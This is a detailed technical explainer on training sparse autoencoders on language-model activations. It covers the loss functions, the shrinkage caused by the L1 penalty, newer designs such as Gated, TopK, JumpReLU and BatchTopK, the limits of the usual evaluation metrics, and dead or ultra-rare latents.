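# Training sparse autoencoders on language model activations: the difficulties and the public tools

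## Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and how they are judged

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates a vector of numbers from inside the larger network as a weighted sum of a few directions drawn from a long list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. SAEs are part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs.

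### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer, the standard design for language models, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this design in terms that later interpretability work adopted. At each token position the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table. Each layer then reads from the stream and adds its output back in. At any layer, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. The layers also pass information to one another through it, so it is an obvious place to look for what the model has computed.

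The individual numbers in the vector have no particular meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. The hidden units inside a layer, its neurons, look more promising because the activation function acts on each one separately. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so one can't tell from its firing which of these the input contained.

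The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and under this hypothesis each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. A space with d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like faint activity in others, which is called interference. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, they are seldom active together and there is little interference.

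*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active all the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented more of them, in overlapping directions. Real models have crowded residual streams, which seems likely to encourage such packing. By the 2021 paper's estimate, halfway through a 50-layer transformer about 100 times as many neurons have written to the residual stream as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over from toy networks to real ones, and they offered three working definitions of "feature" without settling on any.

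If superposition holds, finding the features is a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. Given many vectors, the task is to find a set of directions such that each vector is a combination of a few of them. Even when the directions are known, finding the fewest that combine to give a particular vector is computationally intractable in general. An SAE approximates the solution with little compute. Bricken and colleagues preferred it partly because it is less powerful, since a stronger algorithm might find structure that the language model itself cannot access.

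Lee Sharkey and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a one-layer model, were among the earlier groups to try related methods on transformers. Two 2023 papers then set the pattern for the field. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They had a language model describe what each direction responds to and then predict its activity on new text from the description alone. The SAE's directions scored higher on this test than neurons and the directions from two classical statistical methods, though the lead shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. One direction in their SAE responded to Arabic script, which made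 up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that direction was active.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be one activation vector. The SAE has a hidden layer of n units, the latents, with n usually far larger than the number of entries in x. (Many papers call the latents themselves "features", which assumes the point at issue.) An encoder computes the latent activations z, and a decoder turns them back into an approximation x̂:

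z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix W has one row for each latent, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder matrix D has one column for each latent, which is that latent's direction; together the columns form the dictionary. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise a loss, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write as

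loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse copy. The L1 penalty is a workable substitute for penalising the number of active latents directly. That number gives gradient-based training no useful gradient, because it stays constant as activations change and jumps only when a latent switches on or off.

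An SAE could cut the sparsity penalty in half without changing x̂ by halving every latent activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing each decoder direction at length one. They also gave the encoder and decoder separate weights, whereas Cunningham and colleagues had used a single matrix for both. For similar features, the encoder rows pointed further apart than the decoder directions, which helped the SAE distinguish the features.

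For example, suppose x = (3, 1) and an SAE has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The encoder rows equal these directions, b is zero and c is (−0.2, −0.1, 0). The encoder's raw outputs are 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 for the first latent, 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for the second and −1.8 + 0.8 = −1 for the third. ReLU turns the last into zero, so z = (2.8, 0.9, 0) and the third direction goes unused. The decoder returns x̂ = (2.8, 0.9), which gives a squared error of 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. L0, the count of active latents, is 2, and the L1 sum is 2.8 + 0.9 = 3.7. At λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.05 + 0.37 = 0.42. A perfect copy, with latents (3, 1, 0), would have a loss of 0.40, so training can still improve this SAE. Because of the L1 penalty, however, the loss is lowest when the active latents fall slightly short of the exact values, an effect called shrinkage.

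The training data need no labels. Researchers run ordinary text through the language model, collect the activation vectors from one place in it, shuffle them so that each batch mixes many documents, and train the SAE on them. Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million passages through their one-layer transformer, took the vectors at 250 tokens from each, and trained on about 8 billion of the 10 billion vectors without repeating any. Less data can be enough for small models. Joseph Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, used 300 million tokens for each SAE. He stored the vectors for only about 500,000 tokens at a time, refilling and reshuffling the store whenever training had used half of it.

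### The usual scores

Papers on SAEs nearly always report some version of explained variance, L0 and loss recovered. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), for example, uses these three as its measures that need no human judgement.

Explained variance measures how closely the SAE reconstructs the activations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) defines it as one minus the ratio of the SAE's mean squared error to that of a baseline that always returns the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and the baseline scores 0. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error instead, so a reconstruction that is off by the same constant vector every time still scores 1. The two definitions agree when the average error is zero.

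L0 measures sparsity as the average number of active latents per token. It has to be read alongside explained variance, because an SAE can always reconstruct activations more accurately by activating more latents per token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million to 34 million latents on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

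Loss recovered concerns the language model's behaviour. Run the model on some text, swap the real activation for the SAE's copy at the chosen layer, let the remaining layers carry on, and measure how well the model predicts the next token. The measure is cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. Call the model's normal loss A, its loss with the SAE inserted S, and its loss Z when the activation is set to zero instead, a procedure called zero ablation. Then

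loss recovered = (Z − S) / (Z − A)

An SAE that does no harm scores 100%, and one that does as much harm as deleting the activation scores zero.

An SAE's explained variance does not always predict how much it damages the model. Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with twelve layers, have about 25,000 latents each and were all trained the same way. The unmodified model has a loss of about 3.3.

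| Layer | Explained variance | L0 | Model's loss with the SAE inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.24 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.75 | 3.48 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65.47 | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.16 | 3.57 |

The SAE at layer 11 reconstructs slightly more of the variance than the one at layer 8, but inserting it degrades the model clearly more. The SAE at layer 3 misses only 3% of the variance, yet inserting it degrades the model about as much as inserting the layer 8 SAE, which misses more than 7%. Evidently, some small parts of an activation strongly affect later layers. Squared error doesn't account for this because it weights each part by its size.

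Loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is, because the score uses a very weak baseline. Setting the residual stream to zero wipes out everything the model has computed so far, which makes its predictions terrible. Suppose a model's normal loss is 2 and zero ablation raises it to 12. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.2 then recovers 98%, which sounds nearly perfect. But a gap of 0.2 is large for a language model, because loss falls slowly as developers spend more on training.

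Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4 and inserted it into the model. It scored 98.2% against the zero-ablation baseline, but a language model trained from scratch could reach the same loss with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The second figure is much more informative because it compares the damaged model with a working one instead of one whose activations have been zeroed. It is still a single average over text, so it cannot show which of the model's abilities suffered.

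Bricken and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that zero ablation may be an "especially bad baseline". Their main SAE recovered 79% of the loss, and they reported that a transformer trained from scratch with a small hidden layer could reach similarly high percentages. Their 79% doesn't mean that their SAE was worse than OpenAI's, because they zeroed only one layer's neurons and left the rest of the residual stream intact. That damages the model far less than zeroing the residual stream, so the same increase in loss from an SAE gives a lower percentage recovered.

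### A target that no one can measure

A better baseline would not remove the main difficulty. Researchers already have the activations, and they train SAEs to get latents that are interpretable, so that a person can say what makes each one fire, and faithful, so that they match what the language model represents and uses. Cunningham and colleagues suppose that every activation is a sparse sum of "ground truth" directions, and that a good dictionary contains a close match for each of them. An SAE would be simple to grade against a list of those directions, but no one has such a list, and it is an open question whether a single correct one exists.

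Training therefore optimises a stand-in, which is squared error plus a sparsity penalty. Templeton and colleagues had no gold-standard measure of a dictionary's quality, so they used the training loss as a "useful proxy" because low losses tended to go with interpretable latents when λ had a reasonable value. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single satisfactory metric and did not find one. A measure from information theory looked promising, but it favoured some dictionaries with hundreds of active latents per token. They ended up combining reconstruction error with toy models, counts of how often each latent fires (some never do) and reading many examples by hand.

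Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could devote a separate latent to every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent per token, the best possible score on both error and sparsity, but it would reveal no structure. Real SAEs have a finite number of latents, so this example proves only that the two scores cannot define success, not that they mislead in practice.

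Checking whether an SAE has found the right features requires a case where those features are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained several SAE designs on them. When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance, which most researchers would consider respectable, but one of the three had matched just 3 of the 3,200 directions. In a second test, with a few common features and many rare ones as in natural text, four designs each explained 71%. The best recovered 43% of the directions and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Artificial data can be unrepresentative, but these were built to fit the assumptions behind SAEs, with true features that are sparse directions, and explained variance still did not distinguish the better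 dictionary from the worse ones.

In some language models, a few activation values are enormously larger than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a nearly perfect explained variance, however poorly it reconstructs the rest. Delisle and Tan report a dictionary with an explained variance of 99.96% that missed 33% of the variance in the other directions. They propose a sensible remedy, which is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The problem also makes explained variances from different models hard to compare unless one knows how much of each model's variance lies along a single direction.

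Scoring interpretability directly can also mislead. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the scrambled model. Under automated scoring, where a language model describes each latent and then predicts when it fires, the median latent from the scrambled model scored higher than the median latent from the real one. Many of the scrambled model's latents fired on only one particular token, which made them very easy to describe. The ranking flipped when the researchers looked at effects on the output. A language model judged whether the tokens that each latent makes more likely fit its description, a task on which guessing scores 0.5. The median was 0.74 for the real model's latents and 0.5 for the scrambled model's. Effects on the output play no part in SAE training, so they could serve as an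 independent check.

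## How the sparsity penalty distorts activations, and the designs that replaced it

Researchers penalize L1 instead of L0 because L0 gives training no useful gradient. Lowering an activation always lowers the L1 penalty in proportion, so latents that contribute little end up at zero. But the penalty pushes down just as hard on the latents that should stay active.

### Shrinkage

Consider an SAE with a single latent whose decoder direction has length one. Suppose the input is exactly a times that direction, so that a is the true activation, and call the latent's own activation f. The loss is

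(a − f)² + λf

Its derivative with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which equals zero at

f = a − λ/2

Activations can't be negative, so the best f is zero whenever a is λ/2 or less. With λ = 2, a true activation of 10 becomes 9, one of 2 becomes 1, and anything up to 1 becomes 0, so weak activations lose the largest share of their value. Reproducing the 10 exactly would give a loss of 20, all from the penalty. Lowering f to 9 adds 1 to the squared error and takes 2 off the penalty, for a total of 19. The latent is active either way, so the change makes the SAE less accurate but no sparser.

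Statisticians knew this effect from the lasso, a 1990s regression method with the same penalty. Wright and Sharkey drew attention to it in SAEs in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024). They cite a result from Cunningham and colleagues, who found that inserting an SAE at layer 2 of Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its cross-entropy loss) from 25 to 40. Shrinkage may not account for all of that increase, since an SAE can also activate the wrong latents or learn poor directions.

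*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) measured shrinkage separately. Its measure, γ, is the number that minimizes the squared error when all of an SAE's reconstructions are divided by it. A γ of 1 means no overall bias, and a lower value means that the reconstructions are too short. For L1 SAEs on the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, γ was between 0.77 and 0.88 in the runs where most latents stayed alive. Larger values of λ generally gave a lower γ.

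### The decoder loophole

A latent with activation f and decoder vector d adds a vector of length f‖d‖ to the reconstruction, but the plain L1 penalty depends only on f. Training can therefore lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking f and lengthening d in proportion. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every decoder vector at length one.

Anthropic later adopted a different cure, which it described in the April instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes. The decoder columns can take any length, and the penalty becomes

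λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Rescaling no longer lowers the penalty because it leaves each product f‖d‖ unchanged. After training, the researchers rescale every column to length one and adjust the encoder to keep the SAE's output the same. They believed this was their most important change since 2023, but it doesn't remove shrinkage. Replacing f with f‖d‖ in the derivation above gives the same shortfall of λ/2, and the note still lists shrinkage as an area for improvement.

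### Fine-tuning and the tanh penalty

Wright and Sharkey proposed correcting the activations after training. They train an SAE with the L1 penalty as usual, then remove the penalty and fine-tune a few of the parameters, such as a scaling factor for each latent. Without the penalty, the activations can return to their proper values. The other parameters stay fixed, because fine-tuning all of them without the penalty would risk losing the sparsity or the interpretable directions.

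Correcting the shrinkage after training does not fully repair an L1 SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took an L1 SAE for a one-layer model, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the improvement they got from their own design, the Gated SAE. In a similar test, Gao and colleagues kept an L1 SAE's decoder and its choice of active latents on each token, then solved for the activation values that gave the lowest error. The values rose on average, which is consistent with L1 having shrunk them, but the SAE still reconstructed worse than one trained without the penalty. So L1 training must also affect which latents fire or which directions the SAE learns, and rescaling can't fix either.

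Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) tried replacing the L1 penalty with a tanh function, which rises almost linearly from zero and then levels off. A latent on the edge of activating gets the same push towards zero as under L1, but a strongly active one gets almost none, so the penalty barely shrinks it. At a given L0, the new SAEs recovered more of the model's loss, often by a wide margin.

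The tanh penalty improved both L0 and loss recovered, but the resulting latents were much harder to interpret. The researchers traced this to latents that fired very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. Adjusting the penalty and the architecture didn't get rid of them. One theory was that L1 keeps latents rare because it penalises strong activations. In its simplest form, this theory didn't fit the evidence, because a large enough tanh penalty should then have removed the frequent latents, and it did not. Anthropic set the method aside.

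### Separating detection from size

Gated SAEs separate determining whether a latent is active from estimating how active it is, because the sparsity penalty is necessary for the first but only distorts the second. For each latent, the encoder computes a gate value and a magnitude value. If the gate value is above zero, the magnitude value gives the latent's activation. Otherwise the activation is zero. Both values use the same encoder direction and differ only in scale and offset, so the design adds just two parameters per latent.

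A gate that is either open or closed passes no gradient back, so training needs a workaround. Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate value. The penalty alone would push every gate shut, so they add a term that requires the decoder to reconstruct the input from the gate values as well. This keeps a gate open where its latent is useful. The term does not update the decoder, so the shrunken gate values can't distort the dictionary. Performance fell when the researchers let the term update the decoder.

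Since the gate and the magnitude share a direction, the result is equivalent to a single encoder with the JumpReLU activation function, which outputs zero up to a threshold and passes larger values through unchanged. In the paper's invented example, a latent's raw value averages 2 when its feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and noise makes half the values positive when the feature is absent. A plain ReLU fires on all those false positives. Raising its cut-off to 1 removes most of them, but ReLU outputs only the amount above the cut-off, so a true 2 comes out as 1. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 removes the same false positives and still returns 2.

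A training step takes up to 50% more compute for a Gated SAE than for an L1 SAE, so the researchers gave the L1 SAEs 50% more latents (about 197,000 against 131,000) to make the comparison fair. The runs below are from layer 20 of Gemma-7B, whose normal loss is 2.54.

| Design | L0 | Loss recovered | Model's loss with the SAE inserted | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10.4 | 91.87% | 3.93 | 0.77 |
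| Gated | 10.0 | 96.70% | 3.11 | 1.00 |
| Gated | 12.3 | 97.14% | 3.03 | 1.00 |
| L1 | 27.8 | 97.15% | 3.03 | 0.88 |
| Gated | 28.0 | 98.53% | 2.79 | 1.00 |

The Gated SAE matched the L1 SAE's performance with 12.3 active latents per token instead of 27.8. With about 28 latents each, the Gated SAE increased the model's loss by roughly half as much as the L1 SAE did. The percentages of loss recovered make this difference look smaller because they use zero ablation, a weak baseline. A loss of 3.03 is still far above 2.54, so neither SAE with 97% recovered is close to harmless.

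The source of the improvement is less clear. The researchers also replaced the encoders with a slower search algorithm that picked latents from each dictionary. The best L1 dictionary then did nearly as well as the best Gated one, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from the encoder rather than the directions. They also concede that L1 SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents, which inflate L0 and contribute little, and that cutting these off after training might close some of the gap. Gao and colleagues similarly found that training with a weak L1 penalty and adding a threshold afterwards was sometimes better than training with a stronger penalty.

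The evidence that Gated latents are more interpretable was also weak. Raters scored 342 latents as 0, 1 or 2 for interpretability, without knowing which design each came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. This is good evidence that they aren't much worse, but it doesn't establish that they are better.

### Choosing the number of active latents

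TopK, which Gao and colleagues brought to language-model SAEs from earlier work on autoencoders, removes the sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. The training loss is only the squared error, so nothing pushes the surviving activations down. When Gao and colleagues solved for the best activation values, as they had for L1 SAEs, the TopK values showed no tendency to rise. Choosing k also sets L0 directly, whereas an L1 SAE requires trial and error with λ.

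With 32,768 latents, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than L1 SAEs at the same L0 and about as well as Gated SAEs. Their advantage over L1 SAEs grew with the number of latents. In a test with 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, TopK did less damage to the model's predictions than the other designs, including Gated.

Gao and colleagues also tried to predict when each latent fires, using explanations built from short token patterns and checked on new text. The explanations correctly predicted more than 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK latents as for L1 latents, with only slightly more false alarms. This makes sense because TopK discards weak activations, many of which seem to be noise. But the patterns are too simple to test latents that respond to anything subtler.

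In June 2024 Anthropic repeated the comparison and confirmed that Gated and TopK SAEs performed much better than L1 SAEs and similarly to each other. Its researchers scored 100 latents by hand without knowing their source and saw no clear difference in quality. Very frequent latents appeared again. In a run with k = 100, dozens of latents fired on more than a tenth of tokens and were mostly uninterpretable, but the researchers were satisfied with the frequent latents at k = 20. They concluded that the tanh penalty "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least in wide and very sparse SAEs.

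TopK also has drawbacks. It uses exactly k latents on every token, however much information the token carries. It also adapts too closely to the chosen k. Raising k slightly after training improves reconstruction, but raising it further makes reconstruction much worse. Adding a second reconstruction loss that uses 4k latents, at one-eighth weight, fixes this but slightly reduces accuracy at the original k. TopK also relies on an extra loss term, AuxK, to stop latents from dying, and its latents tend to vary more with the random seed.

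### Learning the threshold

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained the JumpReLU function directly. Each latent has its own learned threshold θ, and the loss is the squared error plus λ times L0, the number of active latents. The encoder and decoder are trained only to reconstruct the input, so the penalty doesn't shrink the activations, and sparsity depends on the thresholds. The number of active latents can vary from token to token.

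This brings back the problem that L0 has no useful gradient, and the paper's main contribution is a way around it. For a single token, a tiny change in θ makes no difference unless the latent's raw value happens to lie right at the threshold. Averaged over all tokens, the loss does change smoothly, because raising θ slightly turns the latent off on the few tokens whose raw values were just above it. Each time, the penalty falls by λ and the squared error rises by some amount I. The gradient of the average loss with respect to θ is

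(average of I at the threshold − λ) × p(θ)

where p(θ) is the density of raw values at the threshold. In training, the researchers estimate this from the tokens whose raw values fall inside a narrow window around θ. If the latent reduces the error by more than λ on those tokens, the threshold comes down and the latent fires more often. If it reduces the error by less, the threshold goes up. This is a form of straight-through estimator, a technique that substitutes a usable gradient where the true one is zero.

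The window width ε and the starting value of θ are both new settings. If the window is too narrow, few tokens fall inside it and the estimate is noisy, while a wide window biases the estimate. The researchers report that their defaults carried over well to other models and layers.

"Jumping Ahead" compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, training each on 8 billion tokens. At the same L0, JumpReLU consistently beat Gated on the model's loss and matched or slightly beat TopK. Five people rated 405 latents in total and found the designs about equally interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK both had more latents firing on over 10% of tokens than Gated did, but these never made up more than 0.06% of an SAE's latents. The paper calls JumpReLU "a mild improvement", which seems right, since the results come from one model family and the lead over TopK is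 often very small. JumpReLU also takes less compute to train because it avoids the Gated SAE's extra decoder pass and TopK's sorting.

### Sharing the budget across a batch

BatchTopK keeps TopK's direct control of sparsity but lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pool the latent activations for all n tokens in a training batch and keep the n × k largest. For example, suppose k = 2 and the batch has two tokens, the first with activations 9, 7 and 6 and the second with 5, 1 and 0.5. TopK keeps 9 and 7 for the first token and 5 and 1 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 9, 7, 6 and 5, so the first token has three active latents and the second has one. In a trained SAE, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. Very few were active on the marker at the start of each text, which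 carries little information.

A token's active latents now depend on which other tokens are in the batch, which would be awkward when studying a single sentence. After training, the researchers therefore replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold. To set it, they take the smallest activation the rule kept in each of several batches and average these values. The finished SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every latent.

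BatchTopK differs from JumpReLU training mainly in that the researcher sets the average L0, rather than setting the penalty on each active latent and finding out what L0 results. *Priors in Time* (2025) writes BatchTopK as an optimisation problem with a single multiplier λ shared by the whole batch, whereas TopK has a different one for every token. One can think of λ as the penalty on each active latent, which in BatchTopK follows from the chosen L0. Bussmann and colleagues call the lack of direct control over L0 a major drawback of JumpReLU. That is somewhat overstated, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already trained JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty on the distance from a target L0.

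Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small and one of Gemma 2 2B, using 1 billion tokens. BatchTopK beat TopK on both models and JumpReLU on GPT-2 small. On Gemma, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels, but did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest, k = 16. The researchers did not test whether BatchTopK's latents were as interpretable, but expected them to be because its design is so similar to TopK's.

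### Designs in use in 2026

Anthropic's later recipe combines several of these ideas. The January instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes SAEs with JumpReLU activations and, once again, a tanh penalty:

λ Σ tanh(4fᵢ‖dᵢ‖)

The penalty includes the decoder length, as in Anthropic's 2024 version, to close the loophole. The tanh function levels off quickly, reaching 0.96 when f‖d‖ is 0.5 and 0.999 when it is 1. For all but weak activations, the sum is therefore nearly a count of the active latents, which makes the penalty in effect a smoothed L0. Anthropic also lets the straight-through gradient reach all the parameters, where Rajamanoharan and colleagues used it only for the thresholds, and adds a small penalty to help prevent dead latents. Anthropic says it hadn't tested each choice separately. It had changed its mind about tanh, but it reports no figures on very frequent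 latents, so the recipe isn't evidence that the old problem had gone away.

By 2026, the SAEs that people download differ somewhat in design from those they train for new papers. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) treats L1-trained ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs as the widely used released baselines. BatchTopK appears often among newly trained SAEs. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE in the paper, with a fixed threshold after training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes it in its comparisons, along with Matryoshka BatchTopK, a variant that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. These are only a few papers, but they suggest that BatchTopK has become a normal choice. Gated SAEs have become less prominent, though JumpReLU uses their central idea.

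Yin and colleagues argue that even the newer designs fix too much in advance. They replace the activation function with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, which adds only 20 parameters, and fine-tune existing SAEs with it while holding L0 constant. This improved reconstruction for L1, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on three language models, and took at most about 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Some of the gain could come from the additional training alone, but when the researchers froze the new function in a control for the L1 SAEs, they found that most of the gain came from letting it change.

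## Latents that never fire and latents that fire too often

None of these designs guarantees that an SAE will use all its latents. Some latents stop firing during training and never start again, while others fire on so many tokens that they are hardly sparse.

### Dead latents and rare ones

A dead latent is one that never fires. No one can check every possible text, so researchers call a latent dead if it hasn't fired over a stated number of tokens. Gao and colleagues use 10 million, following Templeton and colleagues.

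A useful latent can be rare enough to fail this test. Suppose one responds to the name of a small town and fires on a fraction p of all tokens. If its firings are independent of one another, the chance that it stays silent for N tokens is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a chance of e^(−1), or about 37%, of not firing during a check of 10 million tokens and so looking dead. Other checks are much shorter. In January 2024 Anthropic used 2 million tokens to decide which latents to revive during training, and Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of dead latents on 5,000 tokens. The table gives the chance that a working latent looks dead.

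| Length of the check | Fires once in 100,000 tokens | Once in 1 million | Once in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 95% | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| 2 million tokens | under 0.01% | 14% | 82% |
| 10 million tokens | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% |

Real firings come in clusters, which makes the problem worse. A text about a small town will probably name it several times, and the latent then goes longer without firing. If the latent fires five times in every text where it fires at all, the 37% rises to 82%.

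The right number of tokens for checking whether a latent is dead also depends on the size of the SAE. Mendoza-Smith's main SAEs have 4,096 latents, of which 64 are active on each token, so the average latent fires about 78 times in 5,000 tokens. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, fewer than 300 of 34 million latents were active on each token, so the average latent, counting dead ones, fired fewer than 90 times in 10 million tokens. Many latents fire far less often than the average, so the usual check becomes less reliable as SAEs get wider.

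Counting only dead latents can also make an SAE look better than it is. In 2023 Neel Nanda repeated Bricken and colleagues' experiment and described the results in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. He trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer model and found no dead latents. But about 60% of the latents fired on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens. These formed a cluster clearly separate from the ordinary latents, and he could not make sense of those he looked at. Removing them reduced the loss recovered by the SAE only from 92% to 91%.

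The count of zero partly reflects how Nanda trained the SAE. Every 120 million tokens, he reset the weights of any latent that fired on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tokens, including latents that might otherwise have died. When he used the same settings on a two-layer model, he did find dead latents and only a few ultra-rare ones.

### How a latent dies

Take an SAE with ReLU and an L1 penalty. Let r be the error x − x̂ on some token, d the latent's decoder direction and f its activation. While the latent is active, the loss changes with f at the rate

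−2 d·r + λ

Training raises f only if d·r is greater than λ/2, meaning that the latent's direction points far enough along the error for the gain in accuracy to outweigh the penalty. Early in training, most directions are still close to random, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any error. This makes d·r close to zero, so the penalty outweighs the gain. Each time such a latent fires, training changes its encoder weights and offset to make it fire less.

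Eventually the latent's raw value may be below zero on every token. ReLU is flat there, so the encoder gets no gradient. The decoder direction gets none either, because its gradient is −2fr and f is zero. The latent is stuck, even if its direction would reduce the remaining error. It can come back only by accident, for example if a change in the shared offset b raises its raw value. TopK SAEs have no penalty, but their latents can get stuck too, because a latent that never ranks among the k largest gets no gradient.

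Nearly all of Nanda's ultra-rare latents also had almost the same encoder direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For 97.5% of the ultra-rare latents, the similarity to the cluster's average direction was above 0.95. On one input, 95% of the ultra-rare latents fired together. Their decoder directions, however, varied widely. A second SAE trained with a different random seed produced a cluster with almost the same encoder direction, at a similarity of 0.96. When Nanda forced a new SAE to avoid this direction, another cluster formed along a different one.

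In February 2024 Anthropic proposed an explanation. Some of a transformer's neurons are only weakly active across the whole dataset. The SAE subtracts b from its input before encoding it, so the encoder receives nearly the same nonzero number for such a neuron on every token. If this number is −0.2, an encoder weight of 0.5 on that neuron lowers the latent's raw value by 0.1 on every token, just as lowering the latent's offset by 0.1 would. Training pushes down a latent with no useful direction whenever it fires, so it shrinks the latent's weights on the informative neurons towards zero and builds up its weights on the nearly constant ones. The nearly constant neurons belong to the transformer and don't depend on the SAE's seed, so every failed latent ends up with the same encoder direction, whatever the seed. The decoder directions stay close to random because these latents never learned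 anything.

Anthropic says experiments on larger models confirmed some implications of this account, but the account does not fit Nanda's SAE perfectly. According to Anthropic, the shared direction puts almost all its weight on a few neurons, but Nanda had found that the shared direction in his SAE was spread over many.

A commenter on Nanda's post offered a more general explanation, that the ultra-rare latents are still dying. On this account, training moves every useless latent towards an encoder direction that keeps its raw value below zero on nearly all the data. The movement slows as the latent fires less often, because its weights change only when it fires. There may be several such directions, which would explain why a new cluster appeared when Nanda ruled out the first. Nanda found this fairly persuasive, but if it is right, the latents should fire less and less often. Late in training,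 his went from firing on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tokens to between about 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 10,000. His repeated resets make this increase hard to interpret. The commenter suggested leaving some of the ultra-rare latents alone and watching them, which would be a good test.

### How many latents die

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. The share of dead latents grows with the width of the SAE. In Templeton and colleagues' SAE with 34 million latents, only 12 million were alive at the end, so about 65% were dead. Anthropic had reported in January 2024 that more than half the latents in a very large SAE could easily die, even with the remedy it was then using.

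Dead latents waste compute, because the encoder still calculates a raw value for each of them on every token. They also leave the SAE with fewer usable directions than its width suggests, and Gao and colleagues found that this made its reconstructions substantially worse.

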